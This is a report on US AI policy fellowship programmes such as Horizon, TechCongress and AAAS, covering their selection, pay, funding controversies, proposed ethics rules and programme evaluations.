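Applications for Horizon's 2027 fellowship cohort were due by August 30, 2026. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*, which reproduces Horizon's call for applications, describes the selection process. Applicants answer written questions, attend interviews, provide references and complete a short paid work test. Horizon plans to make most offers by the end of November.

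Training runs from January to March, and Rutgers gives its length as ten weeks. It is remote and part-time, so fellows can keep their jobs or finish their degrees. Like the TechCongress orientation, it covers how the federal government works and practical skills such as writing memos and analysing policy. It ends with a weekend in Washington, where fellows meet dozens of people who work on technology policy. Horizon doesn't publish the hours for 2027, but in 2022 most participants trained for about seven hours a week for eight weeks, or about 56 hours before the weekend. That is somewhat more than BlueDot's current governance course.

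The fellows look for a host in April and May. They choose which offices to approach, while Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and helps them prepare for interviews. Most get more than one offer. Horizon reports a matching rate of nearly 100 percent in this call and 100 percent in its January job notice, so at most a handful of fellows can have failed to find a host.

Horizon starts paying fellows when they begin work, usually in the summer. The host directs and supervises all their work. The first term lasts twelve months, or six for junior fellows, and a second term is possible. A fellow can spend the first year at a think tank and the second in Congress or an agency, or the reverse. This is a sensible option for specialists who aren't yet sure they would enjoy working for a politician.

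Early fellows studied biotechnology research in Russia and how to audit AI tools for fairness. One helped run the government's programme of free COVID tests and masks, working in a new office that might otherwise have struggled to find staff. Previous hosts include the departments of Commerce and State, the Senate Commerce Committee and the House select committee on China.

Salaries have risen with each published call. The table's 2023 figures come from the Chronicle's interview, the 2026 figures from what Horizon advertised to applicants, and the 2027 figures from the call that Binghamton reproduces.

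| Annual pay | 2023 | 2026 cohort | 2027 cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | $70,000 | $75,000 | $78,000 |
| Fellow | $105,000 | $113,000 | $130,000 |
| Senior fellow | None | None | $190,000 or more |
| Health care or benefits | Stipend, amount not given | $15,000 | $17,000 |

Fellows in the 2027 cohort also get $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 to move to Washington. Funding a full fellow for one year therefore costs about $150,000, excluding Horizon's staff costs. For the same money, Stanford could have flown about 70 congressional aides to its 2022 boot camp, so a fellow has to be very useful to one office, or stay in government for years, to be worth the price.

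Zwetsloot kept pay moderate because Horizon wants its fellows to move into permanent public service, and he didn't want to attract people who would refuse a government salary afterwards. Pay of $105,000 was clearly consistent with that aim in 2023, but current pay is less obviously so. The Senate's disclosure threshold for 2025 implies that GS-15, the top grade of the ordinary federal pay scale, pays about $125,000 before the supplement for working in an expensive city. A fellow on $130,000 who then takes a job several grades lower could face a substantial cut.

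The senior level, new for 2027, is for people with around 12 or more years of experience, including extensive leadership. Senior fellows will lead projects and advise senior officials. Someone that experienced can earn far more at an AI company, so a lower salary might have attracted nobody. Under the 2025 threshold, a Senate fellow paid $190,000 would have to file a personal financial disclosure, but an ordinary fellow paid $130,000 would not.

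In 2026 Horizon ran a faster version, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, for people who already had government or policy experience. It places them in executive offices as soon as possible, and applications were due on July 22. The ordinary route takes close to a year from application to first day at work, which is too long for an agency that urgently needs someone who understands a new model. A person who has worked in government before presumably doesn't need ten weeks of training on how government works.

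Zwetsloot doesn't regard fellowships as a lasting solution. He told the Chronicle that they are too small to meet the need and that government should have the expertise permanently in-house.

### Whether the fellows are junior researchers in government

It is easy to imagine placement fellows as junior researchers in government. Most aren't junior, many don't do research, and some aren't in government.

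Horizon's junior fellows typically have less than three years of full-time experience and no doctorate. They were eligible only for think tanks in 2026, according to the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* listing, and the same is true for 2027. The executive and congressional tracks are open to full fellows, who usually have at least three years of relevant experience or a PhD, and now also to senior fellows.

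TechCongress also turns away people straight out of a first degree, because its early-career fellows need two to six years of experience after university, though years spent on a master's degree or doctorate count. Seven of the 15 fellows in 2026 are on the senior track. The House's definition of a fellow is also written for people in mid-career. A young researcher who applies to one of these programmes expecting to enter government may therefore spend the term at a think tank or not qualify.

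The restriction seems reasonable. A congressional fellow may have to tell a legislative director that an industry lobbyist is wrong, which is easier for someone who has done the lobbyist's job. A new graduate at a think tank can help with other people's research, and someone can check their work before it reaches an official.

Horizon's total of more than 80 fellows includes those placed at think tanks as well as in government offices, as does its figure of 35 for 2026. The number who have worked inside government is smaller, although a fellow can start at a think tank and move to an agency or Congress for a second term. TechCongress's nearly 140 fellows were all placed in Congress.

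Stanford's student fellowship comes much closer to placing specialists in government. It started in 2023 and sends graduate students with technical coursework to Washington for ten weeks in the summer. Rob Reich leads it with Marietje Schaake, a former elected politician who saw how hard it was for lawmakers to get objective technical advice. The 2024 group had 12 fellows, according to Stanford HAI. Allison Jia worked on the Senate procurement bill through the fellowship. Another student, Julia Lin, went to the Department of Health and Human Services, where she interviewed federal, state and local officials about how they were adopting AI. She also helped write a proposal for a laboratory to support agencies that use it.

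Even in this programme, some fellows work outside government. Jon Ball, a doctoral student, spent his summer at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, where he gave presentations on AI literacy and helped researchers studying demand for skilled trades.

Ten weeks is very little time to learn how an office works and change anything. The Senate committee where Jia worked partly solved this problem by taking students in successive years. In 2023 Liana Keesing helped organise a hearing that contributed to the procurement bill, and the next summer Jia joined a team that consulted more than 100 outside groups and agencies about the bill's text. The permanent staff, who were there for the whole process, could hand the work from one student to the next.

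Other recent graduates do research for government from outside it. Fellows at the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research centre, work with a range of agencies and the White House, as *Recent grads interested in US policy* describes. The institute's staff supply analysis but don't take a direct part in making policy, according to IDA's *Science and Technology Policy Institute (STPI) Fellowship*. The fellows are junior researchers who attend meetings with officials, sometimes senior ones, but work for an organisation that is meant to stay objective.

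### Research fellowships and career grants

Many other AI policy fellowships don't place anyone in a policy office. GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, offer research fellowships, in which a fellow studies a question, usually with a supervisor, and writes a paper or report. An official may read it, and the fellow may later get a government job.

Placement and research fellowships can look alike, especially when a placement fellow works at a think tank. A placement programme recruits someone to lend to another organisation, which then decides what she works on. A research fellow normally stays with the organisation that chose her and has more say over her subject. That freedom is very useful to someone who wants to develop a new argument about how to regulate frontier models, but less useful to a committee with a hearing in a few days.

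Horizon's Career Accelerator is harder to classify because participants look for their own internships, jobs or degree courses. It lasts nine months, from September to May, and offers mentoring, introductions to hiring managers and optional training of up to about five hours a week. Horizon refers anyone who mainly wants a full-time placement of one or two years to its fellowship, according to its notice in the La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)*.

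The Accelerator also gives grants of up to $100,000 per person, which participants can use to support themselves in unpaid or underpaid policy jobs. Its first two cohorts had more than 60 people, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service had committed about $400,000 to them by January 2026. That is less than $7,000 each on average, so grants near the maximum must be rare. Horizon plans to increase the total to more than $1 million a year.

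Suppose a student lives on one of these grants during an unpaid Senate internship lasting several months. Horizon didn't arrange the internship, so she isn't a placement fellow under the definition used here, but a nonprofit is still supporting her while she works for a senator. If she stays for more than four weeks, her supervisor must decide whether the grant is compensation for her services, which the Senate would require the office to report, or only career support.

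## Who pays for the fellows, and whether it biases policy

When a senator's office reports a fellow's outside pay, it names the organisation that pays her, which may itself be funded by someone else. In October 2023, Politico's investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding, through Horizon, more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Nonprofits may lawfully pay fellows, so the dispute that followed was about whether donors who pay for policy staff also influence policy.

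### What Politico reported

Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were helping Chuck Schumer lead the Senate's work on AI at the time, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed requiring companies to have a licence to work on advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Current and former fellows also worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

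Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, would not say how much the organization had spent on fellows since its first grant of nearly $3 million, because the figure was still changing. Zwetsloot said Horizon now operated independently, but he did not answer when Politico asked what share of its funding still came from Open Philanthropy.

Politico also listed ties between the funder and two AI companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. A year earlier, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana. Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, was one of Anthropic's four board members, and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president.

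The evidence most awkward for Horizon was a document, last updated in August 2022, in which Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who shared its concern with "global catastrophic risks" and the distant effects of technology. Open Philanthropy added that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. By October 2023, Horizon's own fellowship page no longer included this language.

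### The critics' argument, premise by premise

Politico's critics each made part of a case that none of them set out in full. Put together, it runs as follows.

- The funder has an interest in how the government regulates AI.
- The fellows work on AI.
- Selection, training or loyalty carries the funder's interest into their work.
- Host offices know too little about AI to notice and correct for it.
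- Policy therefore ends up closer to what the funder wants than it would otherwise have been.

The funder clearly has an interest, since Open Philanthropy has long wanted Washington to address catastrophic risks from AI. Levine didn't dispute that, but he denied that the motive was financial. Moskovitz pledged to put any return from Anthropic back into philanthropy. In 2025 he and Tuna moved an Anthropic stake worth an estimated $500 million into a nonprofit, according to *Who Paid the Journalists Who Demanded Jensen Huang Resign?* in amuse on X, a partisan newsletter hostile to the groups they fund. This mostly removes the prospect of personal profit, but a nonprofit that holds Anthropic shares has more to give away when Anthropic does well, so its staff still have some reason to want the company to succeed.

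The fellows' work matched that interest less closely than the headline suggests. Young's office said that its fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow worked mostly on a law about semiconductors and scientific research. But Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan, and at least two fellows attended a closed Senate forum on AI that September. Open Philanthropy had advertised that fellows would help draft legislation and educate members, so it is unlikely to have expected them to avoid AI bills.

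It is much less clear how the funder's interest would influence a fellow's memo. Zwetsloot said that Horizon does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. This is compatible with the 2022 document, because people who share a funder's stated interests are more likely to apply, even without screening. The first class may therefore have leaned towards catastrophic risk simply because of who saw the advertisement and liked it.

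There is little evidence about the fellows' views. A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner (*Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*) that the fellows disagree about export controls and effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and it is closely tied to Open Philanthropy. Some fellows have published essays attacking the apocalyptic arguments about AI. This is evidence against a strict ideological test for fellows, but a few dissenters don't show what the average fellow thinks. A short anonymous survey of all the fellows would be better evidence than either side has offered.

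The training itself is unlikely to bias fellows, since Horizon's course is mostly about how government works. Loyalty to the donor is a more plausible source of bias, even if no one gives fellows instructions. A fellow who wants a career in AI policy may later apply to think tanks that the same donor supports. Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology $97 million in two grants, and gave RAND more than $15 million in the spring of 2023 alone. Such a fellow has some reason not to write a memo dismissing catastrophic risk. But if she would rather stay in Congress, she has to please the office she works for.

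Host offices replied that they were in charge. Heinrich's spokesperson told Politico that the senator "is the decider" and that senior aides supervise the fellow, and the House Science Committee said much the same. Horizon makes the same promise in the call for its 2027 class (reproduced in Opportunity Desk, 2026). This may all be true, but a legislative director who can reject a recommendation she dislikes still can't easily tell that a memo on the risks of AI left out biased hiring software, or gave it one line when it deserved a page. Zwetsloot himself said that offices lack the expertise to resist corporate lobbying, and if they can't catch a lobbyist's omissions, they probably can't catch a fellow's either.

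### Compared with what?

Even if all four premises hold, a fellow skews policy only relative to what the office would have done without one, and many offices would have asked a company instead. Travis Moore, the founder of TechCongress, told Politico that he asked a company when he was an aide and couldn't understand a cybersecurity bill, and that doing so made him "deeply uncomfortable" (Bordelon 2023, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*).

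Companies also approach congressional offices uninvited. Shaw (2026) reports in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that an industry nonprofit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin that year to meet executives and lobbyists from firms such as Google, Nvidia and Dell. Those firms wanted Congress to override state AI laws, and the aides included staff for the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google $16.5 million, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* (2026). Open Philanthropy's first grant for fellows was much smaller than either amount.

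The sums aren't quite comparable, though. Everyone in a meeting knows who sent the lobbyist, and he leaves before the staff discuss what he said, while a fellow stays for that discussion. A dollar spent on fellows could easily buy more influence than a dollar spent on lobbying, which is a reason to look closely at even cheap fellowships.

Politico itself later reported, in *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, that a campaign led by IBM and Meta had caused key lawmakers to retreat from their more worried statements about AI. Representative Ted Lieu had once said he was "freaked out" by the most advanced systems, but by then he co-chaired the House AI Task Force and was unconvinced that Congress had to crack down on them. This doesn't fit the idea that the network "took over Washington". The fellows may still have moved policy a little toward a focus on catastrophic risk,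 but other people were pushing harder the other way.

### Serving companies, or favouring distant risks

Critics of Horizon make two distinct complaints. One is that the fellows serve AI companies, and the other is that they favour long-term dangers over the harms AI already does. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". Deborah Raji, an auditing expert who later spoke at Stanford's 2026 boot camp, worried that legislators would neglect bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy.

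Journalists often conflate concern about long-term AI risk with support for the AI industry's interests, but someone who fears that AI could cause a catastrophe may want rules that AI companies would oppose. In *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, for example, Lazzaro (2023) quoted Politico on the attention to long-term risk and then presented the fellows as part of a Silicon Valley effort to sway officials from inside.

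Raji argued that only a few companies could cope with the proposed licensing regime, so it would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Levine answered that rules for the most advanced models would burden those companies and spare smaller developers, who would not need a licence. Who is right depends on the threshold at which a model needs a licence. If a licence costs $10 million and only developers of the largest models need one, a start-up with a small model pays nothing and gains on its larger rivals. If the threshold is low enough to include the start-up, the same fee could put it out of business while barely affecting OpenAI. A fellow who helped to choose the threshold could therefore help or hurt the big companies without changing the bill's stated purpose.

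The companies also disagreed with each other. Altman had urged Congress to adopt licensing, while Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in June 2023 that he opposed it because it looked like "picking winners". A fellow could not have served both OpenAI and Anthropic on this question. Export controls on advanced chips, which two Horizon fellows worked on, don't look like a favour to the whole industry either, since they limit what Nvidia can sell. The fellow who went directly from OpenAI to Blumenthal's office is a better reason for concern about company influence than the donor's investments are, because the senator wanted to license the fellow's former employer.

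The complaint about distant risks has more support. The funder cares about those risks, and the 2022 document invited people who did too. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, also gave a plausible account of the harm. He said Congress pays attention to technology only briefly and may get one chance to legislate, so time spent on extinction leaves less for problems such as discrimination. A RAND spokesman replied that analysts can study both. Neither offered evidence on how Congress divides its time. Bills about present harms have continued to appear, including the GUARD Act, which would require chatbots to verify users' ages, so attention to catastrophe has not crowded them out altogether.

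Whether a tilt towards catastrophic risk counts as bias also depends on how big the risk is, which nobody can settle by examining who pays the fellows. Venkatasubramanian called the concern "speculative science fiction". If he is right, the fellows are wasting the time of busy offices rather than drawing attention to a risk they have overlooked.

### Technology companies and the AAAS fellows

Two months after Politico's first investigation, Bordelon reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund six AI fellows whom AAAS had placed in the Senate, a more conventional conflict of interest. AAAS said the companies provided roughly 35 percent of the funding, and foundations, nonprofits and individuals provided the rest. The fellows worked for Heinrich, Rounds, Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy, Mark Kelly and the Senate Banking Committee.

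The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI. He proposed it to the head of AAAS over dinner in July 2023, then wrote to friends who ran technology companies to ask for money. He said he did this on his own initiative, and OpenAI confirmed that he had not acted on its behalf. AAAS moved quickly, and Wagstaff, a machine learning researcher who became Kelly's AI adviser, had her panel interview on August 15, received an offer on August 18 and flew to Washington on August 30 (Wagstaff 2026).

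The case against the AAAS fellowships is at least as strong as the one against Horizon in two respects: the companies have an obvious commercial interest in AI law, and AAAS recruited the fellows specifically to work on AI. As with Horizon, the link between funder and fellow is the weaker part of the case. AAAS said that the companies had no say in who became a fellow or where they went. The fellows had worked in universities and federal agencies as well as at Microsoft, Meta and Google, according to Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023). One came from the research centre GovAI, so technology companies helped pay for a fellow whose background was closer to the kind that Horizon's critics complain about.

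Mundie defended the funding by saying that good policy requires talking to people who build the technology. That is a reason to invite engineers to meetings, where everyone knows their employer, but it doesn't explain why the engineers' employers should pay Senate staff. Stretton compared the arrangement to Bank of America funding people who work on the Banking Committee.

The Senate's rules may be easier on the AAAS programme than on Horizon. One of the two versions of the limit on what fellows may work on applies when their money comes mainly from a single company, individual or industry. The five AI companies that helped to fund AAAS fellows supplied 35 percent of the money, which is too little to meet that test. Horizon's first class depended on one funder, whose money came mainly from one couple. If the Senate looked past the immediate payer, the first Horizon fellows would have been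 closer to falling under the limit than those AAAS fellows.

TechCongress has distanced itself more from the industry. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman provided its first funding, but Moore told Bordelon in 2023 that the organization had taken no corporate money for two years and relied on philanthropies such as the Knight and Ford foundations. He considers it a warning sign when an applicant wants to work only on AI. However, TechCongress has accepted money from Horizon, so it has some connection to the network Politico described.

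| Programme | Known funders | Share from technology companies |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Open Philanthropy; Good Ventures; donor-advised funds | None, by its own account |
| AAAS AI fellows, 2023 | Five AI companies; foundations; nonprofits, including Horizon; individuals | About 35% |
| TechCongress | Reid Hoffman at first; later Knight, Ford and Horizon | None since about 2021, by its own account |
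| Congressional Black Caucus Foundation, two technology fellows | Google; Facebook | Unknown |

Moore argues that technologists make congressional offices better at resisting companies. One of his former fellows, Victoria Houed, helped write an antitrust report on the digital marketplace, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). One example can't establish what fellows usually do, and TechCongress's supporters will tend to remember this one. But it shows that a technologist from outside Congress can do work that large technology companies would not have commissioned.

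The Black Caucus Foundation's fellowships are the hardest to defend, because each carried the name of a single company with business before Congress. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank, called them probably legal and "almost certainly" unethical. Google and Meta said they had no influence over who got the posts.

### The dispute by late 2026

Open Philanthropy has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving, according to amuse on X. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner. The newspaper also counted nine Horizon fellows placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Horizon told the newspaper that its donors, like its fellows, "span the ideological spectrum". It also says it takes no government or corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs,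 a website about grants.

It is hard to check who those donors are. According to their tax filings for 2024, the National Philanthropic Trust gave Horizon $7.5 million and Vanguard Charitable gave it $3.4 million. Both manage donor-advised funds, in which a donor gives money to the managing charity and then recommends where it should go. The filings name the charity but not the donor. The stated purpose of the larger sum is "HEALTH", which doesn't help identify who gave the money.

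In 2023 most critics feared that Open Philanthropy's network would protect AI companies from meaningful rules, but in 2026 the Trump administration complains that effective altruists want too many rules. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, accused groups with ties to the movement of forming a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher regulation, according to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Forlini's *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of trying to strong-arm the military.

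Officials made these attacks against a whole movement, during a campaign against AI regulation, so they add no evidence about what fellows do. They could still affect Horizon, because a Republican office may now hesitate to accept a fellow with that funding. Congress doesn't seem to have changed its rules on fellows in response to either round of criticism.

### Has anyone compared the bills?

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of bills from offices with and without fellows. The evidence is limited to suggestive cases in which an office hosted a fellow and introduced a related bill. For example, Senator Jim Banks hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. His office did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had played a part. But Banks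 might already have cared about chips and China, which could explain both why he asked for a fellow and why he introduced the bill.

Several offices often want the same TechCongress fellow, so a fair test could compare what the successful office produced over the next two years with what the unsuccessful ones produced. Letters to agencies and companies would be a better measure than bills, since the fellows Shorr surveyed had worked on letters far more often. To keep the two complaints separate, readers who didn't know which offices had fellows could score each letter twice, once for the share about catastrophic risk and once for whether it would help or hurt the largest AI companies.

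The result would still be rough, because fifteen congressional fellows is a small sample and one unusually active senator could change it. Offices without fellows may also have heard the same ideas from other sources. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a researcher at RAND, circulated a detailed licensing proposal that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties. If offices with and without fellows all received it, comparing them would miss that part of the network's influence.

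### Disclosure, recusal, pooled funding and public money

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted "full disclosure" of where fellows come from. He asked readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy staff through a foundation that was only nominally independent. Disclosure takes little effort, and it works for trips, where Moore, the journalist, could identify the sponsors of staff tours from gift travel filings. For fellows, it would also have to cover the donors behind the immediate payer. Congress could require each programme to name every donor who supplies more than, for example, 5 percent of its budget, including those who give through donor-advised funds. This would not remove the bias from a fellow's memo, but it would help colleagues and reporters know when to read one more carefully.

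Stretton told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests, draft legislation on them or teach legislators about them. That rule is easy to apply to an engineer on a drug company's payroll, but it would bar a fellow whose funder cares about AI in general from nearly all the work the office wanted her to do. A narrower rule seems workable, under which fellows could not work on any provision that would directly affect a company they recently worked for or one in which a major donor holds a stake. This would have kept Blumenthal's fellow from working on the licensing plan.

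Pooling money from many donors weakens each one's influence if they want different things. The AAAS programme pooled its funding, but five AI companies that all dislike a bill have much the same influence as one donor with 35 percent of the budget. A better pool would cap the industry's total share and include groups that worry about civil rights as well as catastrophe. It would also need strict disclosure, because a donor is easier to overlook in a long list.

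Paying expert staff with public money removes the outside funder, and people on both sides of the dispute prefer it. Zwetsloot hopes that programmes like his will become unnecessary. An aide to Wyden told Bordelon that more money for expert staff would reduce the need for fellowships. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute asked Transformer why Congress relies on the private sector for expertise it could hire itself. Public employees can have biases too, and some will hope for a job at an AI company later, but no outside group would be paying them while they work in government.

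The cost is small by federal standards. The Office of Technology Assessment's last budget was about $45 million in today's dollars, and Graves estimates that a modern equivalent would need closer to $100 million a year. A specialist for each of the 535 members of Congress would cost about $80 million, at about $150,000 each, which is roughly what a full Horizon fellow costs. Kosar thinks the obstacle is political, because voters tend to believe that Congress already has too many staff and few members want to argue for more.

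## What programme evaluations have found

A training programme for policymakers can succeed at four levels: participants may enjoy it, learn from it, work differently because of it, and help their office produce better policy. Suppose a Senate aide takes a three-day course on AI and rates it nine out of ten. A month later, she can still explain what a system card is. When a company's lobbyist visits, she asks why the latest card leaves out a test that the previous one included, and her senator then adds a reporting duty to a bill.

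An evaluator can collect the aide's score in a minute and test her knowledge with a quiz. Finding out what happened in the meeting takes longer, because the evaluator has to ask her or a colleague who was there. The bill is the hardest to assess, because dozens of people will have worked on it and one of them might have added the duty anyway.

Published figures for courses tend to cover only participant satisfaction, such as GSA's 92 percent and Apolitical's 8.6 out of 10. These scores are weak evidence of learning, because participants may well rate a lecture that confirms what they already believe above one that shows them they have misread a bill. Stanford and BlueDot also describe what some past participants did next, but the people a programme chooses to mention are rarely typical.

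Fellowships are easier to evaluate because a fellow spends months in one office, where colleagues can watch her work, but many programmes still don't evaluate them well. In the Rita Allen Foundation's *SciEng Fellowships Report* (2020), which covers fellowships in science communication, many of the staff interviewed regretted the lack of evaluation and wanted better data. They also said they were short of money and staff, and a programme in that position will usually spend extra money on another fellow rather than on evaluation.

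### The 2018 TechCongress evaluation

David Shorr's *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* is mainly about how fellows worked, so it reaches the third level. He interviewed ten fellows, including two who had served in 2016, three who had served in 2017 and five who were still in their offices. He waited until the current fellows' third month so they would have some experience to describe. He also interviewed seven senior staffers, four Democrats and three Republicans, who between them had supervised eight of the ten fellows.

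Shorr usually spoke to the fellow first and used what he heard to prepare for talking to the supervisor. This let him check one account against the other, but it may also have steered supervisors towards the work the fellow was proudest of.

Letters, hearings and office meetings made up most of the work. Three fellows also mentioned roundtables, and three mentioned internal memos or reports. Only one fellow mentioned each of the other tasks, but some of these took up much of that fellow's time. One fellow commissioned many studies from Congress's research services, and another often found information for colleagues on a deadline.

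Some useful work does not appear in the official record, so counting bills would miss it. One fellow called other congressional offices that were promoting technology proposals the fellow considered misguided, and sometimes persuaded them to stop.

Most encouragingly, Shorr found that fellows could take on significant responsibilities within two months, provided they paid attention to how their colleagues worked. In the first month, one fellow noticed that an agency had failed to update its privacy protections as the law required. Another filled in for a colleague who left after two months, until the office found a replacement. A third admitted that at first he had probably created more work than he saved, because colleagues had to fix his work. For a fellow who has only eight and a half months in an office, even two months is a long time to spend settling in.

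Some supervisors compared TechCongress fellows with those from other programmes. One thought the TechCongress fellows were better than some health fellows funded by the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, who tended to want to watch. Another said that AAAS fellows had trouble getting beyond their research specialty. Each comparison depends on one person's memory of a few people.

By its own account, the evaluation "did not focus on judging performance or probing for weakness". Shorr considered the programme's success evident from its placements, its reputation, the satisfaction of fellows and offices, and the two fellows whom senators had hired. He and TechCongress's founder wanted to know what made a fellow effective. That is a reasonable question, but it assumes that many fellows were effective.

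The published version also leaves out Shorr's discussion of possible changes to TechCongress's operations, which is in a separate confidential report. It does include some criticism, reporting that some fellows ended up in dysfunctional offices where colleagues competed for credit, and that fellows wanted more direct advice from TechCongress about which offices to choose.

The people Shorr interviewed also had reasons to soften any criticism. The supervisors had received a free member of staff and might have wanted another. Shorr promised not to name who said what, but an appendix lists all 17 interviewees and their offices, so a colleague could probably guess who made some of the comments.

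The best questions in the interview script were about what the office had learned. Shorr planned to ask fellows whether their colleagues had come to understand technology better and whether the office had changed where it went for advice, and he had a similar question for supervisors. If the answer was yes, some of the benefit might last after the fellow left. The report doesn't tally the answers, though, so it provides much better evidence about fellows' work than about lasting effects on their offices.

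### What host offices thought of AAAS fellows

AAAS fellowships offer a larger sample, though mostly outside AI. USAID's *Final Monitoring, Evaluation, and Performance Report* covers 133 fellows who worked at the agency, then responsible for US foreign aid, between 2018 and 2022, on subjects such as nutrition, infectious disease and biodiversity. The contractor that employed the fellows prepared the report with AAAS and USAID, so all three were partly reporting on their own work.

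At the end of each year, the programme invited each host office to complete a survey rating fellows from one to five. Only one office did so in 2018–19, when programme managers scheduled 26 site visits. The number of responses rose to 14 the next year and 28 the year after, once the programme started pressing offices to reply. Training records for 2020–21 list 38 fellows, so the response rate that year was about 74 percent if offices returned one form per fellow.

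| What offices rated | 2019–20 (14 responses) | 2020–21 (28 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| The fellow had a meaningful impact on the office's work | 4.93 | 4.79 |
| The fellow did valuable tasks that the office would not otherwise have completed | 4.93 | 4.82 |
| The fellow's general scientific skills added value | 4.79 | 4.79 |
| The fellow's specialist knowledge added value | 4.29 | 4.46 |
| Overall performance | 4.71 | 4.93 |

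An average of 4.93 from 14 offices means 13 gave the highest mark and one gave the next highest. Scores like these can't distinguish a good fellow from an outstanding one. Some of the offices that didn't reply may also have been less satisfied.

The second row comes close to measuring what would have happened without the fellow. But almost any competent person provided free to an overstretched office will complete tasks that the office would otherwise have left undone. Finding out whether scientists are especially useful would have required asking offices to compare a fellow with another kind of extra employee.

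Specialist knowledge got the lowest score in both years, which fits Shorr's conclusion that fellows know far more than an office can use. The finding may not apply to AI specialists, who often work in offices that want someone specifically for AI. By contrast, a cancer biologist at an aid agency could easily spend the year on other topics. Still, the finding suggests programmes should be careful about choosing the most expert applicant over one who reasons well and writes clearly.

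The fellows had more complaints, including cancelled travel and remote work during the pandemic, poor health insurance and a change of employer. One wrote that AAAS and the contractor had done very little to support them. Others loved their placements, and USAID hired some of them permanently, although it doesn't say how many.

Other programmes could copy the site visits. The manager spoke to the supervisor alone for 10 to 15 minutes, then to the supervisor and fellow together, and finally to the fellow alone. Each could complain in private while there was still time to act, whereas an end-of-year survey would come too late for that.

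AAAS also advertises that 76 percent of its alumni continued to advocate for a specific policy and that 88 percent gained lasting professional connections. If these figures come from an alumni survey, people who still feel attached to the programme were probably the most likely to answer. The 76 percent figure also doesn't measure whether the policies were good.

### How many fellows become staff

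TechCongress told Shorr that the clearest form of success was conversion, in which a host office keeps a fellow as permanent staff. It hopes good fellows will persuade offices to create jobs for technology specialists. Conversion is stronger evidence than a supervisor's praise because the office must then pay the salary itself.

Two TechCongress fellows had become congressional staffers by 2018, one in Senator Ron Wyden's office and one in Senator Brian Schatz's. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (December 2025) reports that 30 of the 130 fellows placed to date had become full-time congressional staffers and that five more were joining them, for a total of 35, or 27 percent. The 130 appears to include everyone the programme has ever placed in Congress. Elsewhere in 2025, TechCongress put the number of fellows at 123, which would raise the rate to 28 percent.

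The meaning of the 35 is less clear. TechCongress describes it as the number of alumni "serving as staffers", but seems to have calculated it by adding the latest five to everyone who had converted before. Some of those earlier alumni have probably since left Congress, so fewer than 35 may well have been working there at the end of 2025.

Two of the five new staffers list AI among their subjects, one as an adviser to Senator Cynthia Lummis and the other on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. A third handles export controls on emerging technology for the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The remaining two are legislative assistants with broader jobs, so conversion doesn't necessarily give an office a dedicated technology specialist. One of them covers labour and trade as well as telecommunications and emerging technologies.

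TechCongress (2025) also reports that two-thirds of its alumni work in the public sector and "social impact spaces". This figure is higher than the 27 percent conversion rate because it includes jobs outside Congress. TechCongress gives the example of Victoria Houed, who went from Congress to Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organisation, then to a federal post on AI policy, and now works on a way for people to apply for government benefits by text message. These may all be valuable jobs, but the 27 percent figure is more relevant to a donor who wants to know how many technologists stay in Congress.

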